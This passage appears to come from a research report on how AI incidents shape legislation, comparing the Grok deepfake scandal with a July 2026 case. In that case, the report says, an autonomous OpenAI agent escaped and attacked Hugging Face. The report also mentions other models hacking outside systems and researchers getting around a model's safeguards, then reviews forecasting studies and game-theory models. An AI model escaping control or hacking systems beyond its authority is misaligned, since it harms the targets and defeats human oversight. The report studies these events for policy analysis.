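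The UK government's reversal on a deadline for removing images is better evidence that the Grok incident changed a decision. In December the government had refused an amendment that would have given platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. On 19 February it adopted the same deadline, and *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*, its announcement, mentioned Grok. But ministers may also have had other reasons, since one said in the January debate that the government was studying how takedown deadlines worked in other countries.

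The policing bill became law on 29 April with both the ban and the deadline, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) explains that it also created an offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and gave ministers power to make further rules on illegal AI-generated material. In January, a peer had complained that the government was resisting amendments to the bill and asked it to accept one on chatbots.

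| UK measure | Position before 3 January | What Grok probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Offence of creating intimate deepfakes | Law since June 2025, but not in force | The date |
| Ban on nudification tools | Government promised it on 18 December | Little, except perhaps the timing |
| 48-hour takedown deadline | Government refused it in December | The decision |
| Rules for chatbots | Peers were asking for them | The decision or the timing |

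The measures that follow a scandal may not cover the system that caused it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, pointed out that the ban on nudification tools seemed to apply only to apps with no other function. Grok has many other functions. The chatbot offence may close that gap, but someone who recorded only "nudification banned" after the January announcement would have missed the problem.

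The scandal also did not lead to the broader AI law that some peers wanted. In the debate, Liberal Democrats asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models before release. The minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and would not speculate about future bills. Parliament acted on the harm that had just occurred and on proposals its members had already drafted.

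### A ban and a postponement in one EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act and delaying some of its rules. The proposal, as summarized in Niestadt's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), included no ban on sexual deepfakes. The Council, which represents the member states, added one on 13 March 2026, and two committees of the European Parliament proposed one five days later. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" and partly credits a coalition of 57 members of the Parliament.

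The ban moved quickly because the rest of the amendment had a deadline. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the amendment's main purpose was to postpone them. Lawmakers therefore treated it as a top priority, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), from the law firm White & Case.

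From 2 December 2026, the law bans AI systems that produce intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies can still sell an image generator if it has adequate safeguards against such use, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The same law postpones companies' duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for AI safety components in regulated products to August 2028.

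This makes the law hard to classify. A researcher listing safety laws that followed the scandal would include it, although it also gave companies more time before they had to meet safety duties. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered it through the Parliament, said that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The other, Michael McNamara, emphasised the ban. The Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, but it is unclear from the vote how many members supported the ban, because some may mainly have wanted the delay.

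The postponement was in the proposal before the scandal, so it was not a response to Grok. If the scandal had not happened, the EU would most likely have adopted the same delay but no ban. The scandal therefore probably made EU law stricter than it would otherwise have been, even though the law as a whole relaxed some rules.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful AI models to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, such as a loss of control. Ignoring the order would cost the company up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies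 would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Having no kill switch would cost up to $2 million a day.

The bill left its hardest questions to a government cybersecurity agency, which would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered. This may be partly why its sponsors could introduce it about a week after the news, though they may also have had a draft already.

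The executive branch could also impose some binding restrictions without a vote in Congress. In June the Commerce Department had used this kind of power to place export controls on two of Anthropic's models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everybody. The department lifted the controls later that month. The kill switch bill would give another department such a power, but Congress had to pass it first.

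On 24 August, Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, cited the Hugging Face incident to argue for adding language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He wanted a committee to vote on the bill in September.

By mid-September there was no shortage of bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the kill switch bill and three others:

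- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks, while blocking state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models.
- John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it.

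None had enough support to pass. The plan to block state laws put off some Democrats and AI safety advocates who might otherwise have supported a safety bill. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a solution to be ready for a vote, partly because the midterm elections were so close. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that week.

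The White House kept changing its message. On 14 September President Donald Trump called the concerns about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the White House two weeks later, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A forecast based on any one of these statements could have looked wrong within weeks.

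Hawley held a Senate hearing on 30 September, about 11 weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Sam Altman declined an invitation that OpenAI said had arrived only the previous Friday. Hawley argued that companies should pay if their agents "crash a hospital ER" or shut down a bank, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI agents because some require proof of intent. He thought people could already use consumer protection law and ordinary negligence claims to hold developers to account.

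By the next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

In early December three major proposals to regulate advanced AI were before Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, a description that fits the July incident well. Most of its provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

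OpenAI responded sooner, as companies usually do, announcing that it was "improving and adding stronger protections around future training and evaluations". Cyert and March would expect this kind of narrow fix, but the announcement is too vague for an outsider to check. A forecaster asked whether OpenAI would "strengthen its safety practices" could answer yes within a week without knowing whether another escape had become less likely.

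### The two cases compared

| | Grok | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | People in the images, mostly women, and some children | A company |
| Attribution to AI | Immediate | About a week, with confirmation from the developer |
| Ready proposal | UK: an offence awaiting a start date, and a bill in progress. EU: a bill with a deadline, but no ban in it | Several competing bills, none with enough support |
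| Main opposition | X, and US pressure against a British ban on the platform | The president, most Republican leaders and fear of losing to China |
| First official action | Same day | About a week (the kill switch bill) |
| Binding law | UK: 34 days. EU: 205 days, and 333 until the ban applied | None after about 20 weeks |

The opposition to action on Grok was narrower than it may appear from the table. Sarah Rogers, a US official, said no response was ruled out if Britain banned X. But without banning X, Britain could punish people who made sexual images of others without their consent, and give platforms a deadline for removing the images. Hardly anyone in Parliament would defend making them. In the United States, by contrast, the dispute was over whether to regulate advanced AI at all.

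### What the theories would have predicted

Kingdon's theory of multiple streams fits the British response best. On 3 January, a forecaster using it would have looked for finished proposals and found an offence that needed only a minister's signature to take effect and a policing bill on its way through Parliament. They would have given high probabilities to the offence taking effect early and to a ban on nudification tools, and both happened. They might also have noticed the 48-hour amendment, which supporters could reintroduce after the government had rejected it.

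The same forecaster would probably have missed the EU ban, because the Commission's proposal didn't contain one. They could have anticipated it by looking for bills that were likely to pass soon and open to amendment. Advocates of the ban only had to get a clause added to a bill that businesses already wanted, rather than persuade anybody to start a new law. For predicting AI policy, a list of bills with deadlines may be as useful as a list of ready proposals.

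For the July incident, the theory gives a reasonable forecast only if the forecaster defines "ready" strictly. The United States had several bills, so a forecaster who checked only whether a bill existed would have rated the country as ready. A better test is whether one bill has the support of the people who control the timetable. No bill had that support in September, and the politics stream was also unfavourable. On that basis, a forecaster would have given hearings a high probability and a law by December a low one.

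Birkland's account of focusing events also predicts what happened in Washington fairly well. Groups that already wanted regulation used the incident as evidence, and two of them praised the kill switch bill when it came out. Opponents tried to contain the issue by talking about China or calling the danger exaggerated. But the account doesn't predict which side will win, so either a new law or the lack of one would be consistent with it.

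The social amplification framework explains these incidents less well. Fake nude images were a familiar harm by 2026, whereas a model that attacks a company on its own is strange enough to have high signal value, so the July incident should have caused more alarm. Instead, the national polls barely moved, and the fake images led to the laws. A defender of the framework could reply that it explains concern, not legislation, or that the images also signaled how little control X had over Grok. Both replies are plausible, so these incidents don't refute the framework.

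Baumgartner and Jones would look at whether new groups were getting involved. A good sign of this came on 15 September, when Trahan spoke at a Washington event that also featured Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. If similar incidents keep undermining the industry's claim that it has its models under control, a large law could still follow in 2027, though Baumgartner and Jones's theory would also fit another year of failed bills.

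The Grok scandal met most of the criteria on the warning-shot checklist, since it was sudden, upsetting and easy to attribute, and it provoked a backlash when officials already had measures ready. But the new rules do nothing about AI systems escaping human control, the danger the checklist is meant to help prevent. The July incident was much closer to that danger, but it harmed a company most people had probably never heard of.

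All of these are hindcasts by people who know the results, which makes the theories look better. Nobody can now recreate the forecasts that each theory's supporters would have made in January and July.

### What would have happened without the incidents

How much the Grok scandal affected the chance of the British offence being in force depends on the deadline in the question. Andrews notes that parts of the 2025 Act were scheduled to start at various times up to June 2026. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the scandal the offence had a 15% chance of being in force by 1 March 2026 and a 90% chance by the end of the year, and that with the scandal both chances were close to 100%.

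| Question | Without Grok | With Grok | Effect of Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force by 1 March 2026? | 15% | About 100% | 85 points |
| In force by 31 December 2026? | 90% | About 100% | 10 points |

Both answers are correct. Victims benefit from getting protection a few months earlier. But the smaller number is more relevant to a campaigner who hopes that an AI disaster will produce laws that would otherwise never exist.

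Statisticians usually handle this problem with a comparison group, but there isn't a good one here. Luca and colleagues could compare American states that had a mass shooting with states that did not. But news of Grok reached every country within days, so we can't use another country to estimate what British ministers would have done if they had never heard of it.

Researchers could make a smaller comparison inside the policing bill by listing every amendment that the government refused before January and checking how many it later adopted. If it adopted 2 of 40 unrelated amendments but most of those about intimate images and chatbots, that would be fairly good evidence that the scandal mattered. If it often gave way on unrelated subjects as well, the 48-hour deadline would look like ordinary bargaining. The 2 and 40 are invented, but the real counts should be in the parliamentary record.

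Statements by politicians are weaker evidence. Ministers like to appear responsive after a scandal, so they have a reason to present old plans as new. Their critics want to show that the government was slow to act. In the Lords debate, a Liberal Democrat asked why it had taken "this specific crisis" to bring the offence into force when the government had held the power to do so for months. Both sides had a reason to say that Grok was decisive, even if officials had already been preparing to act.

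It is harder to judge what US policymakers would have done without the July incident, because other events could also have prompted them to act. Before Hawley's hearing, AI companies disclosed other cases in which their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Industry leaders had also issued warnings in September. These events alone might have led to the hearing and the liability bill. The kill switch bill has the clearest link to the July incident, since *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports it as a response to the hack. Even so, a member of Congress who has already drafted a bill can wait for a suitable incident and introduce it the same week.

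The July incident may have affected policy even though no law passed, because an incident can stop a bill as well as prompt one. In September the Obernolte and Trahan bill would have blocked some state laws, but by December none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws. The incident may have made it harder for Congress to weaken state rules, an effect that would not show up in a count of new federal laws. The election and the industry's own warnings could explain the change equally well.

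### Why two cases can't settle it

The two cases differ clearly on all but one or two of the comparison table's six rows, including the victims, the opposition and the available proposals. Any of these differences could explain why one incident had led to binding law and the other had not. The comparison shows only that clear attribution was not enough on its own to produce a law within five months, since officials in both cases soon knew that AI was responsible.

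Even that depends on when a researcher stops counting. In early December the July incident was about 20 weeks old. Twenty weeks after the Reuters report on Grok, in late May, the British offence and the policing act were law, but the EU ban was not. A researcher who stopped then would have recorded that the scandal had produced no binding law in the EU, and tried to explain why.

The policy response could depend more on the country than on the incident. No US federal regulator had officially responded to Grok by 16 January either, although Ofcom was already investigating by then. Senator Ted Cruz called the images a clear violation of a US law passed the previous May, so Congress may have seen less need for a new one. To separate the effect of the country from that of the incident, researchers would need to know what Britain and the EU did after the July attack and what the US government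 did after Grok.

Grok offers a better comparison than the two headline cases because many governments faced the same system in the same week. Indonesia blocked it, Canada's AI minister ruled out a ban on X, and Ireland's communications minister said responsibility lay with the users. The incident can't explain those differences, so researchers could check whether existing powers, ready proposals or relations with the United States do. But the governments were watching one another, and Malaysia acted a day after Indonesia, so their responses may not be independent.

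## Expert forecasts conditional on an incident

Case studies can only cover incidents that have already happened. To forecast the response to a worse one, researchers can ask AI experts and skilled forecasters how likely a law would be if it occurred, as one workshop did in 2023. Two other studies from about the same time examined how much an incident would change forecasters' estimates of the risk that AI destroys humanity.

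### How researchers collect and combine probabilities

Forecasters usually write down a probability and their reasons, read what others wrote, and then revise. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, described by Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions) went through a four-stage process.

For a conditional forecast, researchers need only three numbers from each person, because the fourth follows from them:

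P(law if no incident) = [P(law) − P(incident) × P(law if incident)] / [1 − P(incident)]

Suppose a forecaster gives a law a 12% chance overall, an incident a 20% chance, and a law a 40% chance if the incident happens. The chance of a law if the incident doesn't happen must then be (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.4) / 0.8, or 5%. If the forecaster had said 70% instead of 40%, the answer would be below zero, so at least one of the numbers would have to change. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran this check on 647 sets of forecasts about AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and discarded 13. Six were still impossible after the researchers asked for revisions, and seven implied complete certainty.

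Researchers then have to combine the answers, and in a small group the result depends heavily on the method. If five people answer 5%, 8%, 10%, 30% and 40%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18.6%. If the second person changes their answer to 35%, the median rises to 30%, while the mean rises only to 24%. However, one extreme answer can dominate the mean.

### The 2023 workshop on AI policy

In spring 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. About 20 forecasters and AI experts took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports their median answers.

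The participants estimated a 30% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI models if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance if it did not. Several argued that a warning shot could increase support for policies that were not politically feasible at the time.

"Catastrophe" meant a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, with no minimum number of deaths. The Grok scandal might qualify, because Liz Kendall, a British cabinet member, condemned it, although people could disagree over whether fake images are a disaster. The low bar may explain why participants gave a moderate catastrophe an 80% chance of happening by 2030. They gave only a 2% chance to a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity.

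The definition of a catastrophe also includes part of the response. A disaster that every government ignored would not count as a catastrophe, so the 30% is the chance of limits once a senior official has already reacted. This makes the estimate hard to use on the first day of an incident.

The figures are also somewhat inconsistent. If the yearly chance of a moderate catastrophe were constant and added up to 80% by 2030, there would be about a 33% chance of one by the start of 2025. The overall chance of US limits by 2025 would then be 0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 10%, or about 17%, but participants gave them only a 15% chance by 2027. Different people answered different questions, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves, but a gap of a few points between two of these medians means very little.

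### What happened to the workshop's forecasts

| Forecast from 2023 | Median | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US requires companies to report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, but only until January 2025 |
| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | No |
| US limits computing power for training by 2025 | 30% after a catastrophe, 10% otherwise | No |
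| US limits computing power for training by 2027 | 15% | Not yet |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes |
| US and China sign a treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Not yet |

The forecast about reporting was the clearest miss. In October 2023, about five months after the forecasts came out, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about very large training runs, even though there had been no AI disaster. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, so anyone who checked only the rules in force on the deadline would have scored the forecast as correct.

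The joint commitment is harder to judge. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The companies were to choose the thresholds themselves, so it is debatable whether the promise constrained them.

On the first four rows, the workshop's Brier score is 0.22 or 0.24, depending on whether the 10% or the 30% forecast applies to the fourth. That is barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the reporting rule, and four questions are far too few to judge the participants' skill. No limits came by 2025, and only one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored, so the outcomes also can't show whether a catastrophe makes limits three times as likely.

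### How warning shots changed estimates of risk

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants gave a median 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median among the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, was 0.1%. The two groups looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds.

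One candidate was "escalating warning shots", which required two disasters caused by AI. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage within three days. The second had to occur within three years of the first and kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion in damage. Participants forecast this twice, spending about ten minutes the first time and about an hour the second time.

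| Group and time spent | Chance of the warning shots | Risk of existential catastrophe if they happen | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 23.3% |
| Concerned, one hour | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |
| Sceptics, ten minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Sceptics, one hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The concerned group thought the disasters would mean a more dangerous future in the quick forecasts, but a safer one in the longer forecasts. They may have given more thought to how governments would react. But the researchers had also clarified the question, for example by excluding drone attacks that could have happened without recent AI, and a few people can move the median of such a small group. The sceptics became more worried in both versions, probably because they had not expected AI to be capable of such harm so soon.

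These figures estimate how dangerous AI would be after the disasters and any government response, so they don't show how likely governments would be to act. In an invented example, a forecaster initially puts the risk at 25%. The disasters persuade them that the risk would be 40% if nobody responded, but they also see a 50% chance of a strong response that would cut it to 10%. Their new estimate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, which is 25% again. A forecaster who expected no response and learned nothing from the disasters would also stay at 25%.

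The study included direct questions about US policy, but none about policy after an incident. Two of its questions used the same list of 12 policy ideas by Luke Muehlhauser, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy.

| US policy by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of the 12 ideas under way (ten minutes) | 65% | 15% |
| At least five of the 12 formally implemented (one hour) | 36% | 50% |
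| Government requires tests before AI systems are deployed (ten minutes) | 80% | 10% |

The sceptics gave the harder target more than three times the probability of the easier one. The harder target's deadline was up to a year later, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. A reader could have cited the same study as evidence that superforecasters expected serious AI regulation or that they didn't.

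### The conditional-trees study

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better forecasting questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and ends each branch with an estimate of the risk.

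They ranked some of the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. Questions about alarming but almost impossible events score low, as do questions about likely events that would not change the estimate.

Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, experts and superforecasters both ranked the same warning shot first. In it, AI systems in one country deprive many people of basic rights or services, on a scale far beyond a two-day freeze on card payments. Examples include freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

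If this happened, the experts' estimates of extinction risk would rise by a factor of 1.9 on average, and the superforecasters' by a factor of 13. This is surprising if warning shots make the world safer by prompting governments to act. One explanation is that the event would be strong evidence that AI was already out of control, which could outweigh any benefit from the response. This kind of warning shot might also be unusually hard to recover from, since people who cannot vote or use their money would struggle to demand new laws.

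The samples are also so small that one answer can greatly change the average. Only five experts answered this question. Among the eight superforecasters, one said that the event would raise the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven averaged no change. The mean of all eight multipliers is 13, but the median is close to 1, and the geometric mean (the eighth root of their product) is about 1.8. It is therefore misleading to say that superforecasters as a group would become 13 times as worried, even though 13 is the mean.

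Another question combined a disaster with the response to it. On average, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance both that AI would kill more than a million people without anybody intending it and that a panel of experts would later conclude that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. That could mean a 6% chance of the disaster and a response certain to fail, or a 60% chance of the disaster and a 10% chance that the response would fail. Asking about the disaster first, and then about the response if the disaster happened, would have separated the two probabilities.

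### Why a conditional forecast isn't an estimate of cause

Forecasters can interpret a question that begins "if there is an incident" in two ways. They can estimate what the incident would cause, with everything else staying the same, or what the world would probably be like if the incident had happened, including whatever else that implies. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants did the second. They give the example of a forecaster who becomes more worried on hearing that the US has passed strict AI rules. The forecaster may think the rules are helpful, but infer that something alarming must have led to them.

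The same problem affects the workshop's 30% and 10%. Suppose some governments are already very worried about AI. Their officials are more likely to express concern after a disaster, and that concern makes the disaster a catastrophe under the workshop's definition. These governments are also more likely to limit computing power, whether or not there is a disaster. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical futures in which a catastrophe has no effect on policy. Governments impose limits in 55% of the futures where they were already worried and 5% of the others.

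| | Futures with a catastrophe | Of these, with limits | Futures without a catastrophe | Of these, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government already worried | 100 | 55 | 80 | 44 |
| Government not worried | 100 | 5 | 720 | 36 |
| Total | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |

The totals match the workshop's forecasts, even though the catastrophe has no effect on support for limits. The government is worried in half of the futures with a catastrophe and a tenth of those without one, which accounts for the whole gap between the two forecasts. The participants believed that a catastrophe would win support for limits, and they may have been right, but their forecasts are also consistent with it having no such effect.

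Researchers could ask experts to forecast the response in two futures that differ only by luck. In one, a cyberattack by an AI agent shuts down hospitals for a week. In the other, an engineer happens to notice the same attack in the first hour and stops it. Governments would be equally worried before the attack in both futures, so the difference between the two forecasts would be a much better estimate of how the harm itself changes the response.

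### Forecasting platforms and markets

Public forecasts don't give the chance of a law either. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites anyone to answer four of the study's questions as conditional pairs, with one forecast if the event happens and another if it doesn't, but the pairs are about whether AI will nearly wipe out humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI*, the institute's work now includes expert panels on AI and conditional forecasts about policy, which would be a natural place to ask how likely a law is after an incident.

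Incidents are also a minor subject on these platforms. McCaslin and colleagues collected about 265 questions on the longer-term future of AI, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a site where people trade on the answers. Only 27 concerned harm from AI, compared with 131 on social, political or economic matters.

A prediction market can make a forecast conditional on an incident by cancelling all trades if no incident occurs. People who expect no incident then have little reason to trade, because their money would probably be tied up for months and returned without a profit. An ordinary market on whether Congress will pass an AI safety law by a certain date may be more useful. If its price rose from 10% to 15% within an hour of the first reports of an incident, traders would have judged that the news made a law more likely. Part of the rise could still reflect what the incident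 revealed about AI, and the estimate would be available only after the incident.

### From an incident to a law in four steps

A forecaster can also divide the path from an incident to a law into steps and estimate the probability of each one. For a law to follow after an AI agent freezes card payments, people have to conclude that AI was responsible. Congress has to take up the issue, and somebody needs a finished bill backed by the leaders who control the timetable. Finally, the bill has to pass and the president has to sign it. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented and are for a law enacted within a year.

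| Step | Ten points lower | Central estimate | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to AI | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| A place on Congress's agenda | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| A finished proposal with leaders' support | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Passage | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **All four** | **1.2%** | **4.2%** | **10.1%** |

No single estimate changes by more than ten points, but the highest result is more than eight times the lowest. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but someone who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about all of them.

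The smallest probability deserves the most care, because raising passage from 20% to 30% increases the final figure by half, while raising attribution from 70% to 80% increases it by only about a seventh. Passage is also easily misestimated. If only 5% of AI bills become law, 5% would be the wrong number to use, because most of those bills had neither leaders' support nor a recent disaster to prompt them.

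Dividing the path into steps makes the forecast easier to update. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI confirmed within about a week that its models were responsible. On the central estimates, that would have raised the chance of a law from 4.2% to 6%, and the Senate hearing on 30 September would have raised it to 10%. Congress then had several bills but none with enough support, so the next update would depend on the third step.

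The calculation leaves out laws that take another route. Officials might act before they agree on the cause, or add a clause to a bill that was about to pass anyway, as happened with the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes. The chance of a law by any route is therefore higher than 4.2%, since Congress passes no law only if every route fails. A concerned participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study made a similar point about extinction. When sceptics argued that it was unlikely because so many things would have to go wrong, the participant replied that survival also required many things to go right.

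### How well experts have forecast before

Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions about world politics with deadlines within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one large project in which the average question was open for 214 days. Whether Congress will pass a law within a year of an incident is roughly this type of question, so superforecasters' records are a better reason to trust their policy forecasts than their estimates of the risk that AI will cause extinction by 2100.

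Expertise in how societies work may not improve forecasts much. The Forecasting Collaborative asked teams of social scientists to predict monthly changes in American society over a year, in areas such as life satisfaction and political polarisation. Its 2023 study, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, found that on average the teams did no better than simple statistical models, such as one that extends the recent trend. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. The study did not cover new laws, but its results are a good reason to compare any expert's forecast with a base rate.

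Forecasts of AI's abilities have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with the results at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

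Forecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Superforecasters predicted that it would take until 2035 for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and experts predicted 2030, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

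Judging forecasts by the number that came true requires a probability for each prediction or a base rate for comparison. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. That 48% success rate would be excellent if most people had given each event a one-in-ten chance, but poor if everybody had expected the events to happen.

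Underestimating AI progress can also lead forecasters to mispredict the political response. Someone asked in 2023 about an AI disaster in 2027 would probably have imagined systems only somewhat better than GPT-4, in a country where few people used them. If the disaster happens, it will involve far more capable systems that many voters rely on every day. Those voters may be more frightened by the failure or less willing to give the systems up, so the forecast could understate or overstate the political response.

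## Game-theory models and crisis exercises

Most of the methods described so far cover one responder at a time. But a company deciding how to respond to an incident has to consider whether users will leave and whether regulators will act, while users and regulators are also watching the company. Researchers study this interaction with game-theory models, computer simulations, and exercises in which people act out a crisis.

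### Users, developers and regulators as players

Players in an evolutionary game try a strategy, compare their payoff with another player's, and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so they don't need to be fully rational or well informed. The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors have applied such games to AI regulation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) sets out a basic model with three populations: users, who either trust an AI system and adopt it or stay away; developers, who build safe or unsafe systems; and regulators, who either enforce safety rules or don't.

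Each round brings together one player from each population. In the researchers' numerical examples, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer 1.5.

| User | Regulator | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Enforces | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Trusts | Doesn't enforce | 3.5 | 4 |
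| Doesn't trust | Either | −0.5 | 0 |

Safety pays better only in the first row. Averaged over all the players a developer might meet, the gain from being safe is:

Gain = 1.5 × share of users who trust × share of regulators who enforce − 0.5

Strategies spread by imitation. A developer compares its payoff with another developer's and copies that developer's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)), where the difference is how much more the other developer earns and β is how strongly payoffs influence copying. If safe developers earn 0.22 more, an unsafe developer has a 50.5% chance of copying one when β is 0.1, as in the paper, and a 90% chance when β is 10. Players also occasionally switch strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

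### How an incident changes developers' incentives

Suppose that 80% of users trust AI and 60% of regulators enforce the rules. The gain from being safe is 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.22, so safe development spreads. If an AI agent then freezes card payments and only 40% of users still trust AI, the gain falls to −0.14 and unsafe development spreads.

In this model, losing customers makes developers less careful. Users can't tell safe developers from unsafe ones, so both lose the same sales. Regulators also fine a developer only if somebody adopts its system, so fewer users means fewer fines. Safety would become worthwhile for developers again only if more than 83% of regulators enforced the rules or the fine rose above about 2.1.

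The result reverses if users can find out which developers are safe. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, replaced the regulators with two kinds of news media. Reliable media investigate developers and are usually right about them, but users have to pay for the information. Unreliable media cost nothing and guess at random. The paper's payoffs imply that a developer's gain from being safe is:

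Gain = (2 × accuracy − 1) × value of a sale × share of users who follow reliable media − cost of safety

In one of the paper's settings, reliable media are right 90% of the time, a sale is worth 0.4 and safety costs 0.1. Alongside the earlier example, the table shows what happens in this setting if an incident raises the share of users who follow reliable media from 20% to 50%. The shares are invented.

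| What users do after the incident | Gain from safety before | Gain from safety after |
|---|---|---|
| Stop trusting AI (80% to 40% trust it) | +0.22 | −0.14 |
| Start checking developers (20% to 50% follow reliable media) | −0.036 | +0.06 |

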